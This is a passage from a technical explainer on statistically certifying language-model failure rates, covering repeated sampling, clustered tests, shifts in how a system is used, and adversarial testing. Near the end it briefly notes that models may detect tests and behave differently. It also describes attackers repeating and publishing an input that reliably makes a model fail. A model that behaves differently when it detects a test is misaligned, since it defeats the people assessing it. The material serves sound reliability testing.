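Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies of such systems. Even 114 years is too short a test, because it is only the average wait for one failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take about 30 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years on 10,000 copies.

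They allow one exception, for systems that run rarely but that a tester can run quickly. The expected test time is

(time to test one input × number of inputs in a mission) / allowed failure probability per mission

If each test takes a tenth of a second, the same one-in-a-billion target gives:

| Inputs during use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
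| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider this less promising than it looks. Designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power available, so a system that handles fewer inputs usually spends longer on each one. The tester also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

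Language models fit the exception better than flight computers do. A company can run a thousand copies of a model in parallel by renting more hardware, and the tests don't require an aircraft. Suppose the summarizer takes 20 seconds per summary and the failure-rate limit is 1 in 1 million. Three million trials would take nearly two years one at a time, but about 17 hours on 1,000 copies.

Collecting inputs and judging outputs are harder to speed up. The two hospitals produce 400 summaries a day, so collecting three million different records would take more than 20 years. The three months of records named in the claim yield about 36,800, enough for a zero-failure test of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100,000. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on every summary, judging three million summaries would take them a million hours in total.

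A busy service doesn't fit the exception. A chatbot that gives 20,000 responses an hour gives 200,000 in ten hours. Its failure rate must be below 5 in a billion responses to keep the chance of any failure in that time below 1 in 1,000. Showing that takes about 600 million trials without a failure. Running parallel copies also can't shorten a task that has to happen in real time, such as an agent waiting two days for a supplier's reply.

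### A comparison with self-driving cars

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

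Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than that of human drivers. But two of the Google cars' crashes had already involved injuries, and failures increase the mileage required.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to estimate the death rate, rather than just show that it is below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For the summarizer, estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% would take about 96,000 summaries, 32 times as many as the zero-failure test. Testers who only need to certify that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 should not try to estimate it.

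Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the summarizer would need only 693 trials without a failure. But a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half the time, which gives a customer little protection.

### What one claim costs

The cost of a test is the number of trials multiplied by the cost of producing and judging one output. Suppose a hospital record contains 8,000 tokens and its summary 600. At example prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, generating the summary costs 5.5 cents. A language-model judge that reads the record and the summary and writes a 300-token verdict costs another 5 cents at the same prices. Two physicians paid $150 an hour, each reading for ten minutes, cost $50.

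| Failure limit | Clean trials, 95% | Producing the summaries | Language-model judge | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $16 | $15 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $165 | $151 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $1,650 | $1,510 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | $165,000 | $151,000 | $150 million |

For the claim of 1 in 1,000, the summaries use about 24 million input tokens and 1.8 million output tokens, and cost 0.1% of what the physicians charge to read them. Token prices vary widely between models, but even if they were ten times higher, the physicians would still be by far the largest expense.

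An imperfect automated judge can greatly reduce the cost of testing, even though it requires more trials. The judge that caught 40 of 50 known errors raised the requirement to nearly 5,600 summaries, which cost about $590 to produce and judge. If it wrongly flags 1 good summary in 1,000, physicians review five or six flags for about $280. Confirming the 50 known errors costs another $2,500. The total is about $3,400 instead of $150,000, provided that the 50 known errors were realistic.

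Agents cost more to run. At these prices, a task that reads a million tokens over many steps costs at least $5, or about $15,000 for 2,995 tasks, excluding the cost of judging whether the agent did what it was asked.

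## Repeated samples against more inputs

The hospital summarizer needs 2,995 trials without a failure, each on a new record. New records are often harder to get than extra runs, so a tester might instead run the summarizer ten times on each of 300 records. The value of the extra runs depends on whether failures are scattered across all inputs, as in system A, or confined to a few, as in system B.

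### Variation between inputs and between runs

Suppose a tester draws m inputs independently from the operational profile and runs each one k times. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by mk. Chance affects it in two ways:

- **Between-input variance** is the variance of p(x) across the operational profile. It reflects the luck of drawing easy or hard inputs.
- **Within-input variance** is the average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)). It reflects the luck of the decoder's draws on each input.

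These are Wang's data variance and prediction variance. Averaging over k runs shrinks only the second, while averaging over m inputs shrinks both:

variance of the estimate = between-input variance / m + within-input variance / (mk)

The two variances add up to θ(1 − θ), where θ is the population failure rate. The *intra-input correlation*, r, is the between-input share of that total. It is 0 for system A and 1 for system B. Replacing the two variances with rθ(1 − θ) and (1 − r)θ(1 − θ) gives

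variance of the estimate = θ(1 − θ) / (mk) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which repeated inputs inflate the variance compared with mk independent trials. Dividing mk by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

The table covers a test of 1,000 inputs with ten runs each. It adds a third system, which fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, so its failure rate is also 1%. The last column assumes that the test found no failures and that the tester knows the failure pattern but not the rate.

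| | System A | Fails half the time on a few inputs | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-input correlation | 0 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 1,833 | 1,000 |
| Standard error at a 1% failure rate, in percentage points | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 95% bound after no failures in 10,000 runs | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

A tester who sees no failures cannot tell which column applies, because r can only be estimated from failures. The safe choice is therefore the bound for system B. An input with failure probability p passes all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k, which is at most 1 − p. The chance that all m inputs pass every run is therefore at most (1 − θ)^m, however p(x) varies. Without assumptions about r, the 95% bound is about 3/m, and repeats do not lower it.

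For 300 records run ten times each, that bound is 1%, ten times the summarizer's limit. If the summarizer always failed on 0.5% of records, five times the limit, it would still pass this test 22% of the time.

If some runs fail, the tester can count every input with at least one failure as a failed trial and calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound for m trials. This bound is always safe, but it is very pessimistic when failures are scattered across inputs. On system A, nearly 10% of inputs would fail at least once in ten runs.

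### How strongly real results repeat

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured r for language models that write code. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. With the more detailed prompt, r ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with consistent settings, with a median of 0.74. On average, the five runs either all passed or all failed for about 80% of problems.

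At the median r, the design effect for five runs is about 4, so an interval that treats every run as independent is about half as wide as it should be. In simulations based on three of the models, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals built by resampling problems with all their runs contained it about 95% of the time. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model.

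However, if the question is only how a model does on those 99 problems, an interval that treats the runs as independent is about twice as wide as it should be, because differences between problems add no uncertainty. A certificate for future use has to generalize to new problems, so it cannot use the narrower interval.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked the resulting database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points. If the 10,140 attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.47 points. The difference implies an r of about 0.8 and an effective sample size of about 610. For Kimi-K3, which succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, the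 same calculation gives an r of about 0.5.

These values come from tests with many failures. They do not show what r would be for a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts, because its few remaining failures may follow a different pattern.

### Choosing the number of inputs and repeats

A pilot study can estimate both variances by running each input at least twice. Zhou and colleagues use these formulas:

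within-input variance ≈ average over inputs of [k / (k − 1)] × observed rate × (1 − observed rate)

between-input variance ≈ variance of the observed rates − within-input variance / k

Suppose the summarizer's developer runs each of 1,000 records twice in a pilot. Six records fail both times, eight fail once and the rest never fail, so the failure rate is 1%. The within-input variance is 0.0040, the between-input variance is 0.0059 and r is 0.60.

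The best number of repeats also depends on cost. If a new input costs a and each run, including judging, costs b, then m inputs with k runs each cost m(a + kb). For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

k = √[(within-input variance / between-input variance) × (a / b)]

Suppose preparing a new record costs $2, and a run with an automated judge costs 10.5 cents. The formula gives k = 3.6, or about four runs per record. If two physicians read every summary for $50, the formula gives a value below 1, so each record should be run only once. With the automated judge and a budget of $5,000, the options are:

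| Runs per record | Records | Total runs | Standard error at a 1% rate, in percentage points | 95% bound if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,375 | 2,375 | 0.20 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 2,066 | 8,264 | 0.18 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 1,639 | 16,390 | 0.20 | 0.18% |
| 30 | 970 | 29,100 | 0.25 | 0.31% |

Four runs per record give the best estimate, but only by a small margin. For a zero-failure certificate, one run per record is always best, because only the number of records counts toward the guaranteed bound. The best way to divide a fixed budget between records and repeated runs therefore depends on whether the developer wants to measure a failure rate or certify a limit.

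The pilot's estimate of r is uncertain when failures are rare. If the same 20 failures had come from three records that failed twice and 14 that failed once, r would be 0.29 instead of 0.60. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems predicted r on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, but their models failed 13% to 69% of the time. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to divide a testing budget for AI agents that search for information, cites earlier research showing that such predictions are sensitive to the pilot sample. Even so, the table shows that a moderately wrong k reduces precision only slightly.

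### Four measures for four decisions

Repeated runs are more useful for questions that the average failure rate cannot answer. Systems A and B have the same average but differ on three other measures:

| Measure | System A | System B | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | Whether to certify the system, and how many failures to expect |
| Share of inputs with p(x) above 5% | 0% | 1% | Whether some kinds of request need a repair or a human |
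| At least one success in ten tries | almost 100% | 99% | Whether retries are worthwhile |
| Ten successes in ten tries | 90.4% | 99% | Whether the system can repeat one task unattended |

The share of inputs whose failure rate exceeds a limit is the hardest to measure. If a tester runs each input ten times on system A, nearly 10% of inputs will have an observed failure rate of at least 10%, although none has a p(x) above 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that p(x) is below 5% for a single input takes 59 runs without a failure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. This helps developers find unstable tasks, but which group a task falls into depends on the number of runs. About 90% of system A's inputs would count as "consistently solved" after ten runs, but only 5% after 300.

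Benchmark papers call success in at least one of k tries *pass@k*, and success in all k tries *pass^k*. If an input has c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimated chance of five successes in a row is 8,568/15,504, or 55.3%. Raising the observed success rate of 90% to the fifth power gives 59.0%, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method overestimates the chance on average. The tester should calculate each measure for each input before averaging over inputs. If Kimi-K3 had a 57.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times out of 20 on about one task in 67,000. Li and colleagues estimate the share at 17.6%, which is higher because some tasks are far easier for it than others.

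A system's score can depend greatly on whether it must succeed at least once or every time. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one.

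A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognize the successful attempt and undo the others. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt, but in real use, an agent that has canceled the wrong booking cannot simply try again. Majority voting needs most outputs to be right instead of just one.

These measures can also show the effect of changing a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. That is much more valuable to a customer who gets one attempt than to one who can easily check the output and retry.

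### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers test electronic parts under heat or high voltage to make them fail sooner. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (APST) applies the idea to language models by running the same prompts many times, sometimes at higher temperatures or with small changes in wording. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, and the companion paper *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describe these experiments:

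| Experiment | Models | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Gemma 3N E4B | A selection of safety and security prompts | 100 at each temperature | 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7, 7.6% at 1.0 |
| Few runs | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3N E4B | About 225 | 3 at temperature 0 | 14.4% on average |
| Many runs | The same four | 90 | 100 at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5, 20 at 0.8 | At temperature 0, 19.5% for Gemma and 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B |

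A language model judged the outputs. Failures included harmful answers, gibberish and any reply to a harmful request that did not explicitly refuse it. If only harmful answers are counted, the failure rates in the last experiment were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Broadwater says the calibration estimates rise from near zero after a few runs and stabilize at about 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. He concludes that tests with few runs systematically underestimate the risk. But more runs do not change a prompt's failure probability, so if every prompt gets the same number of runs, the average failure rate has the same expected value after one run as after 100. In the companion paper's description of the same curves, the averages are already above zero after one run and then shift before settling.

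Running a prompt more times raises the chance of seeing it fail at least once. A prompt with a 2% failure probability has a 6% chance of failing at least once in three runs, and an 87% chance in 100. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a separate study of 5,694 prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater found that going from five runs per prompt to 150 doubled the number of prompts that failed at least once, but barely changed the overall failure rate. Three passing runs are therefore weak evidence about a single prompt, but the average failure rate over many prompts can still be accurate.

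Broadwater's test ran each prompt three times per model and found a failure rate of 14.4%. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, no run failed. That share would have been about 65% if each model had failed equally often on every prompt, and 85.6% if every pair had always passed or always failed. The observed share is closer to the second figure, so most of the failures came from prompts that fail often, and a few runs are enough to find those.

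The companion paper also contrasts failure rates from many runs with safety scores from three runs. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.989 over three runs, although Gemma failed 2.5 times as often in the many-run test. Giving half credit to answers that neither refuse nor cause harm does not explain the gap between Gemma's results, because the same scoring gives it only 0.876 on the many-run test. Since extra runs do not change the expected average, the difference probably comes from how the scores were calculated or judged.

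### What the prompts can support

The longer test measures the failure rate precisely for its 90 prompts, but estimates it much less precisely for other prompts, even though each model produced 9,000 outputs at temperature 0. Gemma's 19.5% failure rate has a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points if the outputs are treated as independent, but about eight points for similar new prompts if r is close to 1.

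Gemma's failure rate depended heavily on the choice of prompts. At temperature 0, the model failed 5.5% of the time on the calibration prompts and 19.5% of the time on the 90 other prompts. Repeating the prompts in either set more times would not have revealed the failure rate on the other set.

The companion paper converts the 19.5% into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries. This estimate holds only if users send those 90 prompts, or equally difficult ones, in equal proportions. The prompts are split evenly among 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons, but most people ask a chatbot about other things. The paper says that its failure rates depend on the operational profile. APST can find unstable prompts and compare models on a fixed set, but certifying a failure rate in use requires a sample of the inputs users actually send.

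The effect of temperature also differed between the two experiments. Gemma's failure rate rose with temperature in the calibration experiment, but on the 90 prompts, the failure rates of three of the four models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. A tester therefore cannot assume that a higher temperature is a harsher test, and should use the temperature named in the claim.

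### Comparisons and other sources of noise

Repeated samples help more when a developer compares two models on the same inputs. The same inputs tend to be hard for both models, so much of the between-input variance cancels out when the developer subtracts one result from the other. Wang found that after this subtraction, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between inputs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison of separate scores can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

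Temperature changes the balance between the two sources. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that differences between inputs dominated at temperature 0.2 and differences between runs dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A pilot at one temperature may therefore give the wrong r for another.

Wang also warns against the common shortcut of running a whole benchmark several times and using the spread of the scores as the margin of error. That spread leaves out the variation between inputs. System B would get the same score every time, so its margin would appear to be zero.

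*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance due to prompt wording from the variance due to test items and repeated runs. It also separates out how the effect of wording differs between items, temperatures and models. For example, a new wording might help on one item and hurt on another. How a certificate should treat variation in wording depends on who chooses the words. The summarizer's claim is about prompt version 14, so results from other versions do not belong in its failure rate. In a chatbot, users choose the words, so different wordings are part of the operational profile, and the tester should sample them like any other inputs.

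## When test inputs are related or use changes

Repeated runs of one input tend to fail together, and different inputs that have something in common can too. Suppose the doctors in a large hospital group use thousands of note templates. The summarizer's developer picks 300 templates at random, weighted by how often each is used, fills each with the details of ten patients, and finds no serious errors in the 3,000 summaries. The records are all different, but a layout that confuses the summarizer for one patient may also confuse it for others.

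### Why different inputs fail together

A *cluster* is a group of inputs with a shared feature that could make them fail together. Records from one template form a cluster. So do fifty questions about one insurance policy, because a model that misreads a table in the policy may get many of the answers wrong. The errors that Toles and colleagues found on matching sets of mortgage documents also tended to occur together.

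The turns of a conversation are related because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its later input. An agent that saves a wrong account number can repeat the error in later tasks. A faulty search tool can cause failures across requests that have nothing else in common. If the tool's index lacks last week's laboratory results, every summary that needs them is at risk.

Strigini and Littlewood (1997) give similar reasons for control software in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for a European Space Agency project. A failure may corrupt stored data or be a sign that the computer is overloaded, and either makes another failure more likely. Sensor readings also change gradually, so a program that has reached conditions it handles badly tends to stay in them for a while. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) complained in *Failure correlation in software reliability models*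 that much of the published work did not seriously address such dependence.

### 3,000 tests from 300 templates

If the 3,000 results were independent, the 95% bound would be 0.1%. But if every template either passes or fails as a whole, ten records from one template carry no more information than one, so the test amounts to 300 trials and the bound is about 1%.

Real templates may fall between these cases. If some templates are faulty and the rest never fail, the bound depends on how many of a faulty template's records fail:

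| Share of a faulty template's records that fail | 95% bound after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 0.99% |

A test with no failures doesn't show which row applies, just as with repeated runs of one input, so the safe bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 templates, and one record from each is enough.

The answer is different if the hospital group has only these 300 templates and uses them equally. The developer has then tested every template, so chance no longer affects which templates are in the sample. If the ten patients for each template are a random sample, the clean test does support a bound of 0.1%.

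### Calculating by cluster

Suppose instead that three templates fail on all ten records and six others fail on one record each. That is 36 failures in 3,000 tests, or 1.2%. Treating the tests as independent gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. To allow for the clusters, the developer calculates a failure rate for each template and divides the standard deviation of the 300 rates by √300. The standard error is then 0.58 points, and the effective sample size is about 350.

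For a certificate, counting each of the nine affected templates as one failed trial out of 300 gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 5.2%.

Both calculations need many independent clusters. The table shows the guaranteed bound for 3,000 clean tests divided in different ways:

| Clusters | Tests in each | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 26% |
| 30 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.0% |
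| 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The standard error is also unreliable with few clusters. If 1% of templates always fail and the rest never do, a random sample of 30 templates contains no failing ones 74% of the time, and the calculated standard error is then zero.

### Test order and stored state

Spreading tests over time helps detect an intermittent fault in a shared tool, which sampling more templates doesn't do. Suppose the search tool returns incomplete records during 1% of hours, scattered through the year. If the developer runs all 3,000 tests in one randomly chosen hour, the test misses the problem 99% of the time. Running ten tests in each of 300 randomly chosen hours reduces that to about 5%. Shuffling the templates across those hours also keeps the developer from mistaking an hour of tool failures for a problem with one template.

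Clearing an agent's notes and restoring its database before each trial stops one failure from causing the next. But a test that always starts clean can miss failures that build up over months of use, as with the program that failed when its counter returned to zero. Strigini and Littlewood recommend choosing a trial long enough that successive trials are independent in real use, such as a whole space mission. A trial could be one conversation for a chatbot without memory, or everything an agent with memory does for one customer.

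Such long trials are sometimes impractical. A telephone exchange, for example, handles a continuous stream of calls, and each call changes its stored data. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that calls far apart in time are practically independent. They stress that this is an assumption about how the exchange works, and that testers should check it by experiment or by inspecting the design. The summarizer's developer could run a similar check by comparing how a fresh system and one that has already handled hundreds of other records perform on the same records.

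The tester should report how they defined the clusters, how many there were, and the effective sample size. If no test failed, the safe effective sample size to report is the number of independent clusters.

### Salako and Zhao's model of correlated tests

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied tests that run in sequence. They used a model that Klotz published in 1973, which needs only two numbers. One is the failure rate, θ, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. To keep the overall rate at θ, a failure must follow a pass with probability (1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ). The chance that n tests all pass is therefore

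(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals θ, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)^n. For a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Average run of failures | Chance of passing 2,995 tests | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 2 | 22% | about 6,000 |
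| 90% | 10 | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 97% | about 300,000 |
| 100% | endless | 99.9% | no number is enough |

If failures come in runs of ten, the test has to be about ten times as long. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the first, so running more trials adds no information.

A tester seldom knows λ, so Salako and Zhao use Bayesian confidence, the probability an assessor gives to the claim after combining the test results with earlier beliefs. The assessor might state, for example, a 5% chance of positive correlation (λ above θ). The method then finds the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with the stated beliefs.

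In their examples, this confidence at first rises with each clean test, almost as fast as if the tests were independent, then peaks and falls toward zero. It falls because a long run of passes makes almost every explanation less probable, including a very low but nonzero failure rate. The exception is a failure rate just above the limit combined with perfectly correlated tests, because such a system is almost certain to pass however long the test lasts.

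Even slight doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the bound on a program's failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without a failure, run on a program that cannot be fault-free. If the assessor assumes the results are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

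They also identify cases where dependence does little or no harm:

- Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test less likely to fail, has no noticeable effect on a clean test. It can arise when a tester scatters hard cases among easy ones.
- If the program might have no faults at all, clean tests can't drive the confidence to zero. An assessor who is 70% sure that it is perfect, and gives positive correlation a 5% chance, ends up at worst with a confidence of 70/75, or 93%. More tests can't raise that guarantee.
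- A few failures early in the test rule out perfect correlation, because the system has both failed and passed. Confidence can then approach certainty, but each failure means much more testing.

An argument for certifying a language model can't rely on the possibility that the model is perfect. Salako and Zhao rule out that possibility for self-driving software because such software depends on imperfect machine learning, as the summarizer also does.

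The fall to zero is a worst case that occurs only if endless runs of failures are possible. A tester who resets the system before every trial has good reason to rule out such runs from faults in stored state. Salako and Zhao also warn that the test cases may have been too easy or the judge may have missed failures. More tests of the same kind don't rule out either problem, so the tester has to check the inputs and the judge separately.

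### A new mix of known inputs

Even a sound test can become misleading when people start using the system differently. If the model is unchanged, the tester can sometimes recalculate the failure rate without running new tests. In the earlier stratified test, the summarizer failed on 1.2% of patients who took more than 15 medicines and 0.1% of the others, or 0.21% overall. If a new geriatric ward raises the first group's share from 10% to 30%, the rate becomes

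0.30 × 1.2% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 0.43%

The tester should recalculate the bound as well as the estimate. Using a 97.5% bound for each group keeps the overall confidence at 95%. With 12 failures in 1,000 records from one group and one in 1,000 from the other, the bounds are about 2.1% and 0.56%, which combine to about 1.0% for the new mix.

Reweighting can greatly weaken a bound if a group whose share of use grows was a small part of the original test. Suppose 3,000 independent tests all passed, but only 30 involved kidney patients. If kidney patients become 20% of the workload, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. This is because thirty passes can't rule out a 9.5% failure rate among kidney patients, and 20% of 9.5% is 1.9%.

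The method also assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. This may not hold if patients in the new ward take different medicines from earlier patients. The tester also needs to know how often characteristics occur together. In Strigini and Littlewood's example, 45% of a program's patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A test generator that chose the two characteristics independently would make 4.5% of its patients pregnant men.

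An average may also hide a bad result at one site. If the summarizer fails on 0.02% of records at Hospital A and 0.18% at Hospital B, and both process the same number of records, the average is 0.1%. That average is enough to predict the total number of errors, but Hospital B needs its own figure. Strigini and Littlewood make the same point about dangerous plants that need individual licenses.

### An input type nobody tested

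If nobody has tested a type of input, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose the hospitals start using the summarizer for children, who make up 2% of the new workload. If the bound for adults is 0.1%, the bound for everyone is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% = 2.1%

The true rate is probably much lower, but the adult tests don't show that. The developer can either test the summarizer on children's records or exclude children from the claim.

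In the leap-day program described by Daniels and Tudor, none of the 35,040 failure-free hours fell on February 29. A tester could therefore sort the hours by month, weekday or time of day and reweight them in any way, and the estimated failure rate would still be zero. Daniels and Tudor also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behavior.

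### Many failures at once

For a service with a million requests a day, the leap-day program's long-run failure rate of about 0.07% amounts to an average of 684 failures a day, but the service would have no failures for 1,460 days and then a million in one day.

By comparison, a service with the same traffic and independent failures at a rate of 0.1% would have about 1,000 failures a day, nearly always between 900 and 1,100. The average depends only on the failure rate, but the spread also depends on the correlation between requests on the same day. Under the design-effect formula, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation from about 32 failures a day to about 3,200. Daniels and Tudor cite the 2008 financial crisis as a case where models underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default on their mortgages at the same time.

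Whether it matters that failures come in bursts depends on the harm they cause. Strigini and Littlewood describe a spacecraft that loses one photograph, and the revenue from it, each time its software fails. The average number of failures is enough to predict that loss. If the first failure would end the mission, the operator needs to know how often a burst of failures begins. If the craft can survive a short burst, the length of the bursts matters as well. Bursts also matter in a hospital, where pharmacists may catch one wrong dose every few days but not hundreds in one afternoon.

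A test with many requests can include very few chances for a shared fault to appear. The summarizer's records from July to September contain about 36,800 summaries but cover only 92 days. If none of those days had a shared fault, and days are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with such a fault is 3.2%, or nearly 12 days a year. Showing that these faults affect fewer than 1 day in 1,000 would take more than eight years.

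The developer can cause a known kind of fault on purpose. For example, they could switch off the search tool and count how often the summarizer makes a serious error instead of reporting the problem. If it does so 20% of the time, and logs show that the tool is down 0.5% of the time, outages alone produce a failure rate of 0.1%. At 400 summaries a day, that averages one serious error every two and a half days, but a full day's outage would cause about 80.

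## Adversaries and systems that react to testing

Faulty templates and search tools make failures cluster by accident, and an adversary can make them cluster deliberately by choosing each input after seeing the answers to earlier ones. A failure rate measured in ordinary use does not limit how often an adversary succeeds, because ordinary tests draw their inputs at random. Test results also stop being representative when developers repeatedly tune a system on the same test, or when a model detects a test and behaves differently.

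### The average input and the worst one

Suppose a chatbot has a failure probability p(x) of 1 in 10,000 on every input, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%

A second chatbot has a p(x) of 1 in 100 on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its average is also 1 in 10,000, so an ordinary test can't tell the two apart. Repetition can:

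| Over 10,000 attempts | Every input fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1% of inputs fail 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure, new random input each time | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure, repeating one of the weak inputs | 63% (all inputs are alike) | almost 100% |
| Chance of a failure, repeating any other input | 63% | 0% |
| Average number of failures on the worst input | 1 | 100 |

An attacker who starts with random inputs needs about 10,000 attempts to get a first failure from either chatbot. The next failure takes another 10,000 attempts on the first chatbot but only 100 on the second, where the attacker can keep repeating the input that failed. The attacker can also publish that input, and if it grew to 1% of all traffic, the second chatbot's population failure rate would double.

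A clean test limits how common weak inputs can be. If the population failure rate is below 0.1%, inputs that always fail make up less than 0.1% of use, and inputs that fail at least a tenth of the time make up less than 1%. But p(x) could still be 100% for some inputs, and inputs that ordinary users never send don't count toward the average. Methods for predicting the worst result over many inputs also rely on inputs drawn at random.

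### Claims about a specified attacker

A tester can still bound the success rate of one particular attacker. Each trial is then a whole attack with a fixed number of attempts. The claim has to specify what the attacker knows, which tools it uses, whether it sees the system's replies, and what counts as success. For example, an automated attacker might get 100 attempts at a goal drawn at random from a long list. Running 299 such attacks takes up to 29,900 attempts but counts as only 299 trials. If all 299 attacks fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that this attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time on goals from that list.

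The tester has to clear the attacker's memory between attacks to keep the trials independent. That isn't possible with human attackers, who learn from one attack to the next. If ten people carry out 30 attacks each, the safe course is to treat the 300 attacks as ten clusters, and the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 26%.

A bound for 100 attempts also does not extend to 1,000. If the attacker learned nothing, the chance of at least one success in ten blocks of 100 attempts would be at most 10%. An attacker who learns may do far better in the tenth block than in the first.

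A system that withstands one attacker may still fail against another, so each new attacker requires a new test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reviews defenses for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers broke many of these defenses with stronger attacks than the ones the designers had tried.

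### Randomized smoothing

A worst-case claim covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Cohen and colleagues make such a claim for image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool with changes too small for a person to see. Their method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier out of the original one:

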